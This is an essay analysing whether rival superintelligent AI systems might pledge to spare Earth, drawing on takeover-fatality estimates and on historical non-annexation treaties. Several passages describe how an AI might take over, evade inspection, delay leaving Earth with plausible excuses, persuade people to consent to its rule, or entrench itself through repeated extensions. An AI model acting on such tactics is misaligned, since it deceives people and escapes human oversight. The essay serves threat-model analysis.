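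In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) describes the region that anything leaving Earth today could ever reach, a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius containing about 20 billion galaxies. About three of those galaxies become unreachable each year. The sphere's volume shrinks by one part in 5 billion a year, so a million years' delay would lose one part in 5,000, and losing 1 per cent would take 50 million years. The proportions hardly change for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light, though all of this depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

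A month's delay therefore loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything within reach, or a quarter of a galaxy. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that the proportion matters, rather than the absolute amount, which makes the loss sound like a reason to hurry. A year spent on preparation is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

Earth's sunlight is negligible to an AI with ambitions on this scale. By Ord's figures, the stars within reach give out about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and Earth receives 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that. The AI would lose billions of billions of times more from the delay, but even that loss is a tiny share of the total. Soares's argument works if the AI gives people no weight, but fails if it gives them a weight slightly above one billionth.

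Soares also thinks an AI would have a reason to kill us that does not depend on resources. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks an AI would find it easier to take us apart than to watch us closely enough to prevent that. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for each human would take few resources compared with feeding the human.

### An AI that cares a little

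Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, objected in a comment on Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly because keeping Earth habitable would slow its industry by about a month. If the gain is that small, very faint preferences decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would pay much more than that to protect the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all. He still put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50 per cent.

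This argument holds only if the AI cares at least faintly about people and has no stronger conflicting wish, such as to turn Earth into a datacentre. The AI must also want to keep the people who already exist. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved copy instead of keeping the originals. People who protect nature might similarly edit out the suffering of wild animals if they could.

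He and Yudkowsky develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for ever. They offer these as examples rather than predictions, and they doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference at all. Some of their cases concern how good the future would be, which a pledge to leave Earth alone would not cover, but an AI that wants to improve people would not leave them alone.

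In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, about half the people then alive will die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes". He thinks an AI is about 85 per cent likely to have some small motive to keep people alive. The motive might be its own or come from others who would reward it, such as aliens it expects to meet. Soares also finds it plausible that an AI would store our brain states and sell them to aliens, though that would hardly count as sparing Earth.

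Greenblatt then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that it exists and is enough. After some adjustment, he attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. Most of the rest comes from the takeover itself, since killing people may help an AI to win, and from AIs that actively want people dead. A small motive to spare people would do little to reduce either risk.

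He also gives separate estimates for outcomes that the optimists treat as one. Preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil would take less than that, and keeping them only as digital copies might take a trillionth. An AI that cares very slightly about people has a reason to choose whichever acceptable option uses the fewest resources. Slight caring is therefore much stronger support for a promise that humans will survive than for a promise to spare Earth.

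Greenblatt's 85 per cent estimate is disputed. One commenter on his post could not go above 10 to 15 per cent, partly because anyone who managed to give an AI a sound regard for humans would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees about how the risk is distributed, and expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. There is no superintelligence to test these estimates on, and Greenblatt had earlier put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at a half, then cut it to about a fifth.

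Greenblatt also names three conditions under which a small motive would fail. First, the AI might never get round to acting on it, as human organisations seldom act on their minor goals. Second, the AI might be impatient. A system that values next year's resources 10 per cent less than this year's loses almost 1 per cent of their total value by waiting a month, about 500 million times the loss in galaxies. Third, several AIs might be in an industrial race that they cannot agree to slow down.

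### The years when Earth is expensive

The low estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing Earth all come from comparing Earth with space, but at first an AI controls very little of space. Its mines, power stations and chip factories are nearly all on Earth, and it must use them to build everything it will own later. A system that keeps away from towns, limits its waste heat or moves its factories off the planet early will grow more slowly. If it has a rival, it will fall behind rather than just reach the same size a little later.

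Suppose two equal systems both double their output every year, and restraint delays one of them by three months. The other gets ahead by 19 per cent (2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19), and keeps that lead as both continue to double. If they later divide space in proportion to their output, the delayed system gets 45.7 per cent instead of 50, which is 8.6 per cent less than it would have had. If both had waited the three months, each would have lost only 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its share, more than a billion times less. Faster growth widens the gap between them. If output doubles every month, a three-month lead makes one system's output eight times the other's.

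An AI with only a weak preference for sparing humans would not make that sacrifice. Greenblatt puts a 30 per cent chance on an AI being willing to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping people alive, which he counts as a large motive. If output doubles yearly and the AI faces an equal rival, a delay of about one day would use up that thousandth. Christiano thought this sort of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. One AI can win a much larger share by moving a couple of days faster, even though the AIs as a group gain almost nothing from the extra speed.

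Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quite quickly. If so, that AI would not risk falling behind rivals by sparing Earth, and no other system would be strong enough to hold it to a pledge.

How long sparing Earth remains a major sacrifice depends on how soon industry can move into space. Waste heat is one limit on growth here. Ord puts current human power use at about 12 trillion watts. If that doubled every year, then in about seven years it would equal 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 0.7 °C. Three or four years later, the warming would be about 7 °C. Rivals that both wanted a habitable Earth would have to move most of their growth into space before then. A rival that did not care about habitability could keep building here for longer, because factories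 can tolerate more heat than crops can.

Two rivals that care even slightly about people have good reason to pledge to spare Earth, because each gives up much less if both hold back than if only one does. Each also has good reason to break the pledge unless the other would find out quickly. With yearly doubling, a breach discovered after a week gives the violator a lead of 1.3 per cent, compared with 19 per cent after three months. The obvious way for the injured system to catch up is to stop sparing Earth too, but much of the harm would fall on people. It could instead accept a larger share of space as compensation, but it would then depend on a stronger rival to hand over that share later, which is Fearon's problem again.

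The two systems could also agree that the pledge takes effect only once industry has moved to space. Keeping it would then mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but the pledge would not cover the earlier years, when people were most likely to die. A system that used Earth freely in those years would also build more industry than one that held back, so it might win and be the one that decides whether to spare the planet.

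## The Antarctic and Outer Space treaties: promises about places without residents

Governments have twice agreed not to take an enormous place that several of them could reach. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 covers everything south of 60 degrees South, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers the Moon, the planets and the space between them. Both set up a non-appropriation regime, an agreement that no party may acquire sovereignty over a place or enlarge its claims there. Both are still in force, although neither has police or a court that can compel a state to appear. They are the obvious evidence for anyone who thinks rival AI systems could agree to leave Earth alone.

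### Antarctica: claims on hold

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but kept the option of making them later. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), the United States and Russia still maintain a "basis of claim". The treaty's twelve original signatories were the countries whose scientists had worked in the region during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, as Arctic Portal's *The Antarctic Treaty* explains.

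Under Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961), a state that signs keeps any existing territorial claim and any grounds it might have for a future one, and it need not recognise anyone else's. But while the treaty is in force, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does in Antarctica counts for or against a claim.

Occupying land usually strengthens a country's legal claim to it, so a country with a doubtful claim has a reason to build huts there, and its neighbour has a reason to build more. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, new huts no longer affected anyone's claim, so a state could stop building without weakening its own claim and didn't have to worry that a rival's building would strengthen the rival's.

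Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but soldiers may come to do research or fly in supplies. Whether an air force plane is legal therefore depends on what it is there to do, which someone has to check in person. Article VII lets each state with a vote at the treaty's meetings appoint observers from among its own nationals. They may enter any area at any time without asking permission, and may inspect every station, along with ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. Under Article VIII they answer only to their own country's courts, so the state being inspected cannot arrest them. Each party must also announce its expeditions and stations in advance.

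The Antarctic Treaty's enforcement provisions are much weaker. Parties must make "appropriate efforts" to see that no one acts against the treaty, and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if all the disputing states agree.

Leaving the Antarctic Treaty is slow and depends on other states. Its text gives parties no right to withdraw simply by giving notice. Since 1991, any voting party has been able to call a review conference. If a majority there approves an amendment that has not come into force two years later, a party may give notice and leave after two more years.

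### Outer space: free to use, forbidden to own

The core provision of the Outer Space Treaty, Article II, bars "national appropriation" of any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. No country had a claim to protect in 1967, so the drafters could forbid claims outright instead of freezing them, as the Antarctic Treaty had. Article I allows every state to explore and use space and to go anywhere on the Moon or the planets.

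Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and continually supervise private companies in space, and makes states internationally responsible for what those companies do. If an AI company registered in Delaware sent robots to mine an asteroid, the United States would be responsible for them. But supervision depends on the state being able to stop the company if necessary, and a state could not stop a superintelligence.

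Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not those in orbit, to visitors from other states. Its terms are weaker than those in Antarctica. Access is reciprocal, so a state without a station may have no access to offer in return. Visitors must also give reasonable advance notice. This protects the people inside, since an unexpected arrival at an airlock could be deadly, but it also gives the host time to hide anything it doesn't want seen.

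The Outer Space Treaty does protect objects that people send into space. Under Article VIII, they still belong to whoever owned them on Earth, so a satellite or a lunar rover has a clear owner even though no one can own the land under the rover.

Any party may leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice. A year is reasonable warning among governments, because their strength changes slowly. But if an AI system's industry doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large after that year. People would not keep up with that growth, though a rival AI system might.

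### Why governments have kept them

In the condition for keeping a promise, K + pL ≥ G, the gain from taking (G) was small for both Antarctica and outer space. Neither Antarctica nor the Moon has residents who could pay taxes or serve in an army. A garrison's food and fuel would have to arrive by ship or rocket, and for decades there was little to bring back that anyone would buy. Even now, only five countries have landed on the Moon, according to Jardine's *Lunar Takes #2*. The US Senate consented to the Outer Space Treaty unanimously in April 1967, according to Defense Daily's history of the treaty, and senators would probably have argued more if they had wanted what they were giving up.

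The loss from punishment (L), however, could be very large. The United States and the Soviet Union could hurt each other in Europe, at sea and with nuclear missiles, so neither needed an army in Antarctica to deter the other. *Star Wars* (2025), from the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, traces the space treaties to that balance and says negotiators made space neutral so that neither bloc would gain an outsized strategic advantage. The gain from keeping the promises (K) was mainly shared science and, later, joint American and Soviet missions.

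All these conditions held at the same time, so we can't tell from the record how long either treaty would last without one of them. One is now changing on the Moon. Launches are cheaper, companies hope to sell what they dig up, and governments disagree about what Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids.

### Taking the minerals and leaving the land

The Outer Space Treaty does not define "appropriation". In 2015 the US Congress gave Americans the right to own and sell resources they recover from space, while denying that the United States was claiming any territory by doing so. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. A US executive order of April 2020 stated that the United States does not regard space as a global commons.

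In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Section 10 of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) affirms that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Section 11 adds safety zones, areas around a mine or a base where other signatories agree to give notice and coordinate before they operate. The zones are supposed to be temporary, and signatories are supposed to respect free access. But a zone ends only when its operation does, and the Accords don't limit how long an operation may last.

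The Artemis Accords are a political commitment. They do not amend the 1967 treaty or create anyone to enforce it (Space Daily 2026, *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967*). Countries are still signing them. The number of signatories rose from 59 in December 2025 (Sandler 2025, *Governing Outer Space*) to 76 in September 2026, with Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino (Dooren 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October (Shaw 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). China and Russia have not signed, and their rival project, the International Lunar Research Station, has 13 member states.

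Russia has objected at the United Nations to countries that use national laws to legalise the appropriation of minerals, a complaint cited in *For All Mankind?* (2023). In *Iran Statement at the 65 Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS* (2026), Iran's delegation to the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space (COPUOS) insists that extraction stay within established space law. Governments tried to settle the matter by treaty in 1979 with the Moon Agreement, which calls for an international regime to manage lunar resources. Only 17 countries belong to it now that Saudi Arabia has left, and Sandler finds no spacefaring power among them.

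Some governments have joined both the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords. The Philippines told the UN's legal subcommittee in April 2026 that it belongs to the Agreement and had recently signed the Accords. It has not yet ratified the Outer Space Treaty, which both build on.

A UN working group is trying to write principles that everyone can accept, starting from the UN's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). Its chair, Steven Freeland, told the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, that the group hoped for consensus by 2027, when its mandate ends. At the same session, according to UN transcripts, Luxembourg described its 2017 law as part of a clear framework for overseeing companies, and Indonesia wanted agreements on access and sharing to come before exploration.

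The principles would only be recommendations. The space lawyer Michelle Hanlon thinks the treaty cannot settle a territorial dispute between the United States and China on the Moon (quoted in *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). In November, researchers called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because they feared irreversible damage (Pultarova, *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, 2026).

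No government has claimed any part of the Moon, so on the narrowest reading Article II has held. It may continue to hold even if companies remove everything of value. A promise by AI systems never to claim Earth would have the same gap. A system could strip the seabed, drain the aquifers and surround its machinery with "temporary" safety zones while agreeing that all of it belonged to humanity. The promise would have to cover use as well as ownership, and define its terms before anyone could profit from leaving them vague. Nearly sixty years after the 1967 treaty, its parties still have no regular meetings for agreeing on what its words mean, and Sandler proposes creating them.

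### Staying out and getting out

Neither treaty required anyone to leave. Countries with stations in Antarctica in 1959 kept them, and in 1967 nobody had yet set foot on the Moon. An AI system would make its promise while already operating from datacentres on Earth, drawing power from public grids and perhaps running thousands of firms. An agreement for Earth modelled on Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which froze territorial claims, would preserve the system's position here, but leaving the planet to people would require the system to give that position up.

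A government has to send a ship to break a promise to stay out of Antarctica, but an AI system can break a promise to leave Earth just by delaying its departure. It can say that hospitals cannot manage without it for another year. That may well be true, and the patients may be the first to ask it to stay.

Checking compliance would also be harder than in Antarctica. Inspectors there have a list of stations, and an undeclared base is hard to hide because it needs buildings, fuel and regular deliveries. A copy of an AI system on somebody's servers looks much like any other large file. Even during the pause in Veld's scenario, intelligence agencies hoped only to keep secret datacentres below 5 per cent of the total. If people wanted to keep some AI services, inspectors would also have to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. The air force plane poses a similar problem, but an AI system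 would be far better than a pilot at explaining itself.

Timing also makes this promise harder for AI systems to keep. States gave up the least at the beginning of the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, when hardly anyone could exploit either place, and pressure on the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation (Article II) has come later. AI systems would have to leave Earth at the start, when it is worth most to them.

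Rivals would also have to leave together, because whichever dismantled its factories first would fall behind. Leaving in matched stages under inspection, like the replacement of chips in *AI 2027*, might solve this. The first stage would still have to be small enough that either side could survive if the other cheated.

### Who is hurt by a breach

If Argentina had fortified a bay on the Antarctic Peninsula in 1970, it would have harmed Britain and Chile, which claimed the same coast, and annoyed both superpowers. Any of these states could have sent inspectors and then warships, or made trouble for Argentina on another issue. The states harmed by the breach would therefore have been the same ones that enforced the treaty.

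On Earth, the victims of a breach would be different from the party able to punish it. If one AI system dimmed the sunlight or paved over farmland, people would suffer and might be unable to respond. The other system could respond but might have little reason to. Once industry has moved to space, Earth matters so little to either system that each gives up little by promising to spare it, but also loses very little by overlooking a rival's breach. The other system might prefer to ask for half of what its rival took.

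A rival could still have other reasons to object if a system took Earth. During the early industrial race, it would object to the head start that the breach gave the other system. Later, it might see the breach as a warning that the other system could also break its word over a border between stars, and it might punish the first breach to discourage the second. This is an argument for tying the two promises together, so that a system that takes Earth also loses its rights in space. But then the rival has to be willing to reopen a settlement worth billions of times more than Earth, and it might decide instead that Earth was a special case.

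Promises between rivals to leave an inhabited country alone, such as the one Britain and France made about Hawaii, would be better evidence on this point. Agreements about the deep seabed and the Southern Ocean's fishing grounds do not help, because those places also have no residents.

### Seven claimants, and the treaty held

The Antarctic Treaty has held even though some of its parties wanted the same land. Argentina, Britain and Chile all wanted the Antarctic Peninsula. In 1982 Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands, less than a thousand miles to the north, but both stayed in the treaty, and the fighting did not spread south of the 60th parallel, where the treaty applies. By this June the treaty had been in force for 65 years, through most of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its original signatories.

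The Antarctic Treaty left open whose territorial claims were right. Two AI systems that each thought they had the better claim to Earth could sign something similar without conceding anything. They would only need to agree that nothing either did here while the agreement lasted would count for or against any claim. This is an advantage over a full renunciation, which asks each side to give up permanently something it may think it owns.

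Freezing a claim has the weakness that the claim still exists. If the Antarctic Treaty ended, all seven claims would be where they were in 1959. That may be tolerable for a continent without permanent residents, but people living on Earth would want to know that nobody was holding a claim in reserve. Freezing claims also works only on parties that care about legal title. States care because they value recognition by other states. An AI system strong enough to hold Earth by force would need title only if an equally strong system cared about it.

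Any member of the United Nations may join the Antarctic Treaty, but under Article IX a country that joined after the original signatories can vote at its meetings only while it does substantial research in Antarctica. Rival AI systems might offer humanity membership in their own treaty on similar terms, in which case people could be parties to it without having a vote.

### Present space law turned around

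International law today divides nearly all of Earth's land among states and forbids them from dividing space. The fictional AI treaties instead give the AI systems property in space and exclude Earth from the agreement.

States made promises about places they did not value, such as Antarctica, while carving up the places they did. AI systems with their industry in space would be doing much the same if they made promises about Earth. This supports the analogy, but only once the systems have moved their industry there.

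Such a division would override Article II. If Safer-4 took most of the resources in space on behalf of the United States, that would be national appropriation under almost any reading. If it took them for itself, it could use an argument that Common Wealth attributes to Rand Simberg of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, that the ban applies to nations but not to private owners. Article VI would still make some government responsible for what Safer-4 did. A bolder system might take Mercury apart to build solar collectors and argue, based on the Artemis Accords' view of extraction, that this was not a claim to the planet.

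Governments could allow two AI systems to divide space between them by withdrawing from the Outer Space Treaty, which would take the United States and China a year. They could also amend the treaty, but an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. Either way, the rest of the treaty's more than 110 parties would keep their rights under Article I on paper but lose them in practice to the two AI systems. A promise to leave Earth to humans would therefore deprive humans of rights they now have in space. For example, Luxembourg has the same right today as the United States to send a robot to any asteroid it can reach, but after a division of space it would need permission from the AI system that owned the asteroid.

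## British and French pledges not to annex Hawaii, Tahiti's neighbours, Zanzibar and Siam

Four times between 1843 and 1896, Britain and France promised each other to leave an inhabited country alone. The promises covered Hawaii, the islands near Tahiti, Zanzibar and Siam, which all had rulers and trade, and both empires were taking similar countries elsewhere. They contradict the usual objection to precedents like the Antarctic Treaty, which is that governments have only ever renounced places where nobody lived. They are also closer than that treaty to a pledge by AI systems to leave Earth alone, because the parties were far stronger than the people they promised to leave alone, and those people did not sign.

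### Hawaii: the United States had promised nothing

In 1839 a French captain made Hawaii pay $20,000 as a guarantee of its future conduct. The king, Kauikeaouli, expected trouble with foreign powers and sent envoys to America and Europe to ask for recognition. In 1843 Lord George Paulet, a British naval captain acting without authority, seized the islands, and a British admiral gave them back five months later. On 28 November 1843 the British foreign secretary and the French ambassador signed a declaration in London, reprinted in the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Novemaba 28* (2018). Britain and France promised to treat the islands as an independent state and never to take any part of them, whether directly, as a protectorate or "under any other form". In a protectorate the local ruler stays on the throne, but a foreign power runs the country's foreign relations and often much else. The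 declaration set no end date and no penalty, and Hawaii was not a party to it.

Neither Britain nor France annexed Hawaii, but France put pressure on it. In 1849 a French admiral presented ten demands at Honolulu. A protest against the French action cited the 1843 declaration, according to a newspaper of the time held by the National Library of New Zealand. When France pressed the same demands in 1851, the king's government asked Britain for protection. The British consul-general reluctantly replied that the 1843 promise barred Britain from accepting a protectorate, so Hawaii turned to the United States, which had made no such promise. That March the king provisionally placed the islands under American protection, and his government drew up a conditional deed ceding the whole kingdom.

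The United States wanted other countries to show restraint in Hawaii. In 1842 its secretary of state, Daniel Webster, proposed to Britain and France that no nation should seek special privileges there or colonise the islands further, according to the State Department's *Annexation of Hawaii, 1898*. But the United States did not join a proposed three-way guarantee, and claimed special interests of its own based on trade and proximity, according to an introduction to Tyler's *Special Message to Congress Proclaiming the Tyler Doctrine*. In July 1897 a British MP asked whether a different treaty stopped both Britain and the United States from annexing Hawaii. George Curzon, a Foreign Office minister, replied that it contained no such commitment, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 26 July 1897 vol 51 c1078*).

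By then the queen's opponents had overthrown her, in 1893, with help from the American minister in Honolulu, and had declared a republic when President Cleveland told them to restore her. Teaching American History's *The Annexation of Hawaii* describes how a treaty of annexation failed in the US Senate in February 1898, before enthusiasm for the war with Spain increased support for it. The United States annexed Hawaii that summer. Britain and France had kept their promise for more than 54 years, but Hawaii still lost its independence. Andrade argues in *Great Britain and the Hawaiian Revolution and Republic, 1893-1898* that the islands' future was already decided in favour of the United States, although after 1843 they had seemed likely to drift towards Britain. If Andrade is right, the pledge may have helped the Americans by keeping two competitors out.

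### The Leeward Islands: Britain releases France

Huahine, Raiatea and Bora Bora lie leeward of Tahiti. On 19 June 1847 Britain and France signed a declaration recognising their independence and promising never to take them, even as a protectorate. They also promised never to accept a ruler of Tahiti as ruler of these islands, or a ruler of these islands as ruler of Tahiti, according to the text in the National Library of New Zealand. France already had a protectorate over Tahiti, so without that clause it might have gained the other islands through a Tahitian ruler it controlled. Britain and France later cancelled the declaration outright, although it was the most carefully drafted of the four pledges.

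In 1880 French officials from Tahiti raised their flag on Raiatea at the request of its chiefs. In 1882 a minister told Parliament that the French government had disavowed this as a breach of the pledge, then opened negotiations to end the pledge in return for concessions elsewhere. Meanwhile Britain let the flag stay up. It agreed to a French protectorate for "a strictly limited time", then renewed that permission every six months for seven years.

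Britain first wanted a settlement of fishing rights off Newfoundland in exchange. The two governments signed one in 1885, but it failed because Newfoundland's legislature would not let French fishermen buy bait there. Lord Salisbury, who was both prime minister and foreign secretary, then made the islands part of a bargain about the New Hebrides, some 4,000 km to the west, and explained why in an 1887 despatch. France and Britain had assured each other in 1878 that they would respect the independence of the New Hebrides, but France had landed troops there in 1886. Britain agreed in a convention of 16 November 1887 to end the 1847 pledge once a joint naval commission was working in the New Hebrides and France had returned to its 1878 promise by withdrawing its troops. The National Library of New Zealand holds the despatch and the text of the convention.

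France took formal possession of the Leeward Islands on 15 March 1888. Britain and France did not sign the declaration ending their pledge until 30 May, and they backdated it to 15 March. An MP asked in Parliament about a report that the chiefs would consider the pledge binding until they heard from England that it had ended. The British consul told the chiefs it was "to all intents and purposes abrogated" and advised them not to resist, according to Hansard for July 1888. *From Protectorate To Annexation, 1880-1897* recounts that some islanders resisted anyway, until several hundred French soldiers arrived in 1897.

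Salisbury let France keep Raiatea on the grounds that, after seven years of French government, handing it back to an "aboriginal Administration" was neither desirable nor practicable. Britain had consented to those seven years six months at a time. People could lose Earth through similar extensions agreed between rival AI systems. If one system asked to go on running a country's power grid for another six months, its rival might agree because a blackout would help nobody. After fourteen renewals, few people would remember how to run the grid, and both systems could honestly say that giving it back was impracticable.

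### Zanzibar: an exchange for Madagascar

The third pledge was much shorter. In Paris on 10 March 1862, the British ambassador and the French foreign minister promised to respect the independence of the sultans of Muscat (now in Oman) and Zanzibar. Neither sultan signed. The text, given in Henderson's *Précis of correspondence relating to Zanzibar affairs from 1856 to 1872*, does not mention protectorates, though the earlier two pledges did. When the French consul at Zanzibar invoked the pledge in 1871, the British government of India had to ask London for the correspondence behind it. Germany, which had ambitions in East Africa, joined the pledge in 1886, as a minister confirmed in Hansard.

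Despite the 1862 declaration, Zanzibar's sultan signed an agreement on 14 June 1890 placing his dominions under British protection. Britain had settled the matter with Germany, partly by ceding the North Sea island of Heligoland, and had not consulted France. A minister told the Commons that a protectorate established with the sultan's "full consent" did not breach the 1862 promise, according to Hansard. Salisbury also argued that the declaration protected Zanzibar's independence only from Muscat, as *French African Policy and the Anglo-French Agreement of 5 August 1890* (1969) explains. The French government thought the declaration gave it a veto.

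The dispute ended on 5 August, when France accepted the British protectorate over Zanzibar and Britain accepted a French one over Madagascar, along with a French sphere of influence across much of the Sahara. Salisbury described the desert to the House of Lords as "very light" land. In the same speech, according to Hansard, he said the two governments had once agreed verbally not to establish a protectorate in Madagascar. France had nevertheless taken over the island's foreign relations in 1886. Each empire therefore accepted the other's protectorate over an island it believed the other had promised to leave alone. One MP asked whether Britain was giving up the Malagasy government's right to deal directly with Britain in return for rights in Zanzibar, according to Hansard. Britain ratified the sultan's agreement on 6 August, according to UK Parliament's *Agreement between the Sultan of Zanzibar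 and Colonel Euan-Smith*.

The promise about Muscat lasted much longer. *A Collection of Treaties and Engagements relating to the Persian Gulf Shaikhdoms* (Qatar Digital Library, 1954), a British government collection of treaties in force at the end of 1953, still includes the 1862 declaration. The pledge about Zanzibar had the same wording but failed after 28 years, so wording alone cannot explain how long a pledge lasts.

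The British argument about consent would be especially useful to a superintelligence. A system that had promised to respect people's independence could offer to govern them and, once they accepted, truthfully say that they had agreed. If it was good enough at persuasion, it could get that agreement from almost anyone. A pledge that ends when people consent gives the system a reason to persuade them to do so. The pledge could instead forbid AI government even when people ask for it, but that would take away a choice some of them may want.

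### Siam: a promise about the centre

In 1892, while France was preparing to take Siamese land east of the Mekong River, Siam twice asked Britain for protection. Britain refused and later advised Siam to give up the land "and save the rest". In July 1893 French gunboats reached Bangkok, and Siam gave way. The British then worried about what France would take next. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) shows that the foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, did not want another great military power on British India's eastern frontier. Nor did he want French tariffs to destroy Siamese trade, which Britain practically monopolised. In 1895 his successor sent 130 Gurkha soldiers to occupy a small town on the upper Mekong, planning to withdraw them in exchange for a joint guarantee of Siam.

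Britain and France reached an agreement on Siam on 15 January 1896 without consulting the Siamese government. *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, a dispatch from the American ambassador in Paris, reproduces the text. Each power promised not to send armed forces into the basin of the Menam, the river that runs through Bangkok, or into certain neighbouring areas "without the consent of the other". They also promised not to seek exclusive privileges there or make separate agreements allowing a third power to do what they had ruled out for themselves. Either power could therefore release the other, and although neither could help an outsider, they had no obligation to stop one.

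An MP asked whether calling this a "declaration" made it less binding than a convention, and Curzon answered that its "permanent binding force" was the same. According to Hansard, his precedent for the name was the August 1890 agreement in which France had accepted the loss of Zanzibar's independence.

The pledge covered only central Siam. In *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, Salisbury explained publicly that Britain had chosen the area that mattered to its trade, and that Siam's title to the rest was just as good. In private, he and the French ambassador agreed that neither government would encourage its subjects' ventures in the parts of Siam next to the other's possessions. The Siamese tested his public assurance within weeks by advertising in English newspapers for Englishmen to serve as commissioners near the French border. The Foreign Office told them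 it would not allow such appointments.

In 1904 Britain and France confirmed their promise about central Siam and divided the rest of the country into spheres of influence, "disclaiming all idea of annexing any Siamese territory" (*Declaration between the United Kingdom and France*, British foreign ministry (FCDO), 1905). France nevertheless acquired more of eastern Siam in 1907, and Britain acquired Siamese states in the Malay Peninsula in 1909, though central Siam stayed independent. Jeshurun stresses that Siam negotiated both transfers, and that its American adviser first offered the Malay territory to Britain.

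Lord Lansdowne, a later British foreign secretary, wrote in 1902 that guaranteeing the Menam valley but not the rest of Siam was "unpleasantly suggestive" that foreigners could encroach on the outskirts. A promise by AI systems to leave every city and farm alone might have the same effect on the oceans, deserts and orbits. People would keep the places named in the promise but find it harder to object when the systems took the rest. The systems might even get people to sign each transfer, as Britain and France got Siam to do.

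### What Siam had that the others lacked

Siam was useful to both empires as a buffer that kept them from sharing a border. If either took the Menam valley, the other would have a hostile army much closer to its own possessions. This gave each of them a positive K in the inequality K + pL ≥ G, which means a reason to keep the promise even if nobody punished a breach. Britain had far less at stake in Raiatea and was willing to trade it for a fishing agreement.

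A buffer state has to be able to govern itself, or a neighbour may decide it has to move in. In 1894 the British foreign secretary considered a protectorate over Siam, but noted that it would take a considerable military force. Siam could not defeat Britain or France, but its able diplomats could make each fear that it would turn to the other. The Foreign Office apparently suspected Siam's foreign ministry of feeding alarming stories to Britain's inexperienced representative in Bangkok. Yet when he reported rumours in July 1894 that a Siamese prince was negotiating for a French protectorate, London was alarmed and within weeks began to reconsider its whole policy.

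Hawaii also had a government, and Britain and France cited its ability to manage foreign relations as a reason for their 1843 declaration, so having a state was not enough to keep a country independent. Siam also faced no equivalent of the United States, which was strong, had growing interests in Hawaii and had made no pledge. Lansdowne worried about Germany and Russia, but neither had a position near Siam comparable to America's in Hawaii. Four cases are too few to show how much each advantage mattered, and all four countries might have lost their independence sooner without the pledges.

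Earth would be a useful buffer between rival AI systems only while most industry is still here. During that time, each system would lose a great deal if the other seized Earth, so it might prefer to leave the planet in human hands. Once the systems have their industry elsewhere, a border between them could run anywhere in space, and Earth would no longer be a meaningful buffer. People could still try diplomacy like Siam's, but they would have to mislead or divide systems that understood them much better than the British Foreign Office understood the Siamese government.

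### When two rivals prefer to release each other

Suppose two AI systems have promised each other not to take Earth, which is worth 10 to either of them alone or 5 to each if they divide it. If one took all of it, the other would inflict a loss of 20, leaving the taker 10 worse off than if it had kept its promise. Each system can therefore rightly expect the other not to act alone. But if they cancel the promise together, neither punishes the other and each gains 5. This is the problem of mutual waiver. The promise does not protect people here, because neither system counts their loss, which might be 1,000.

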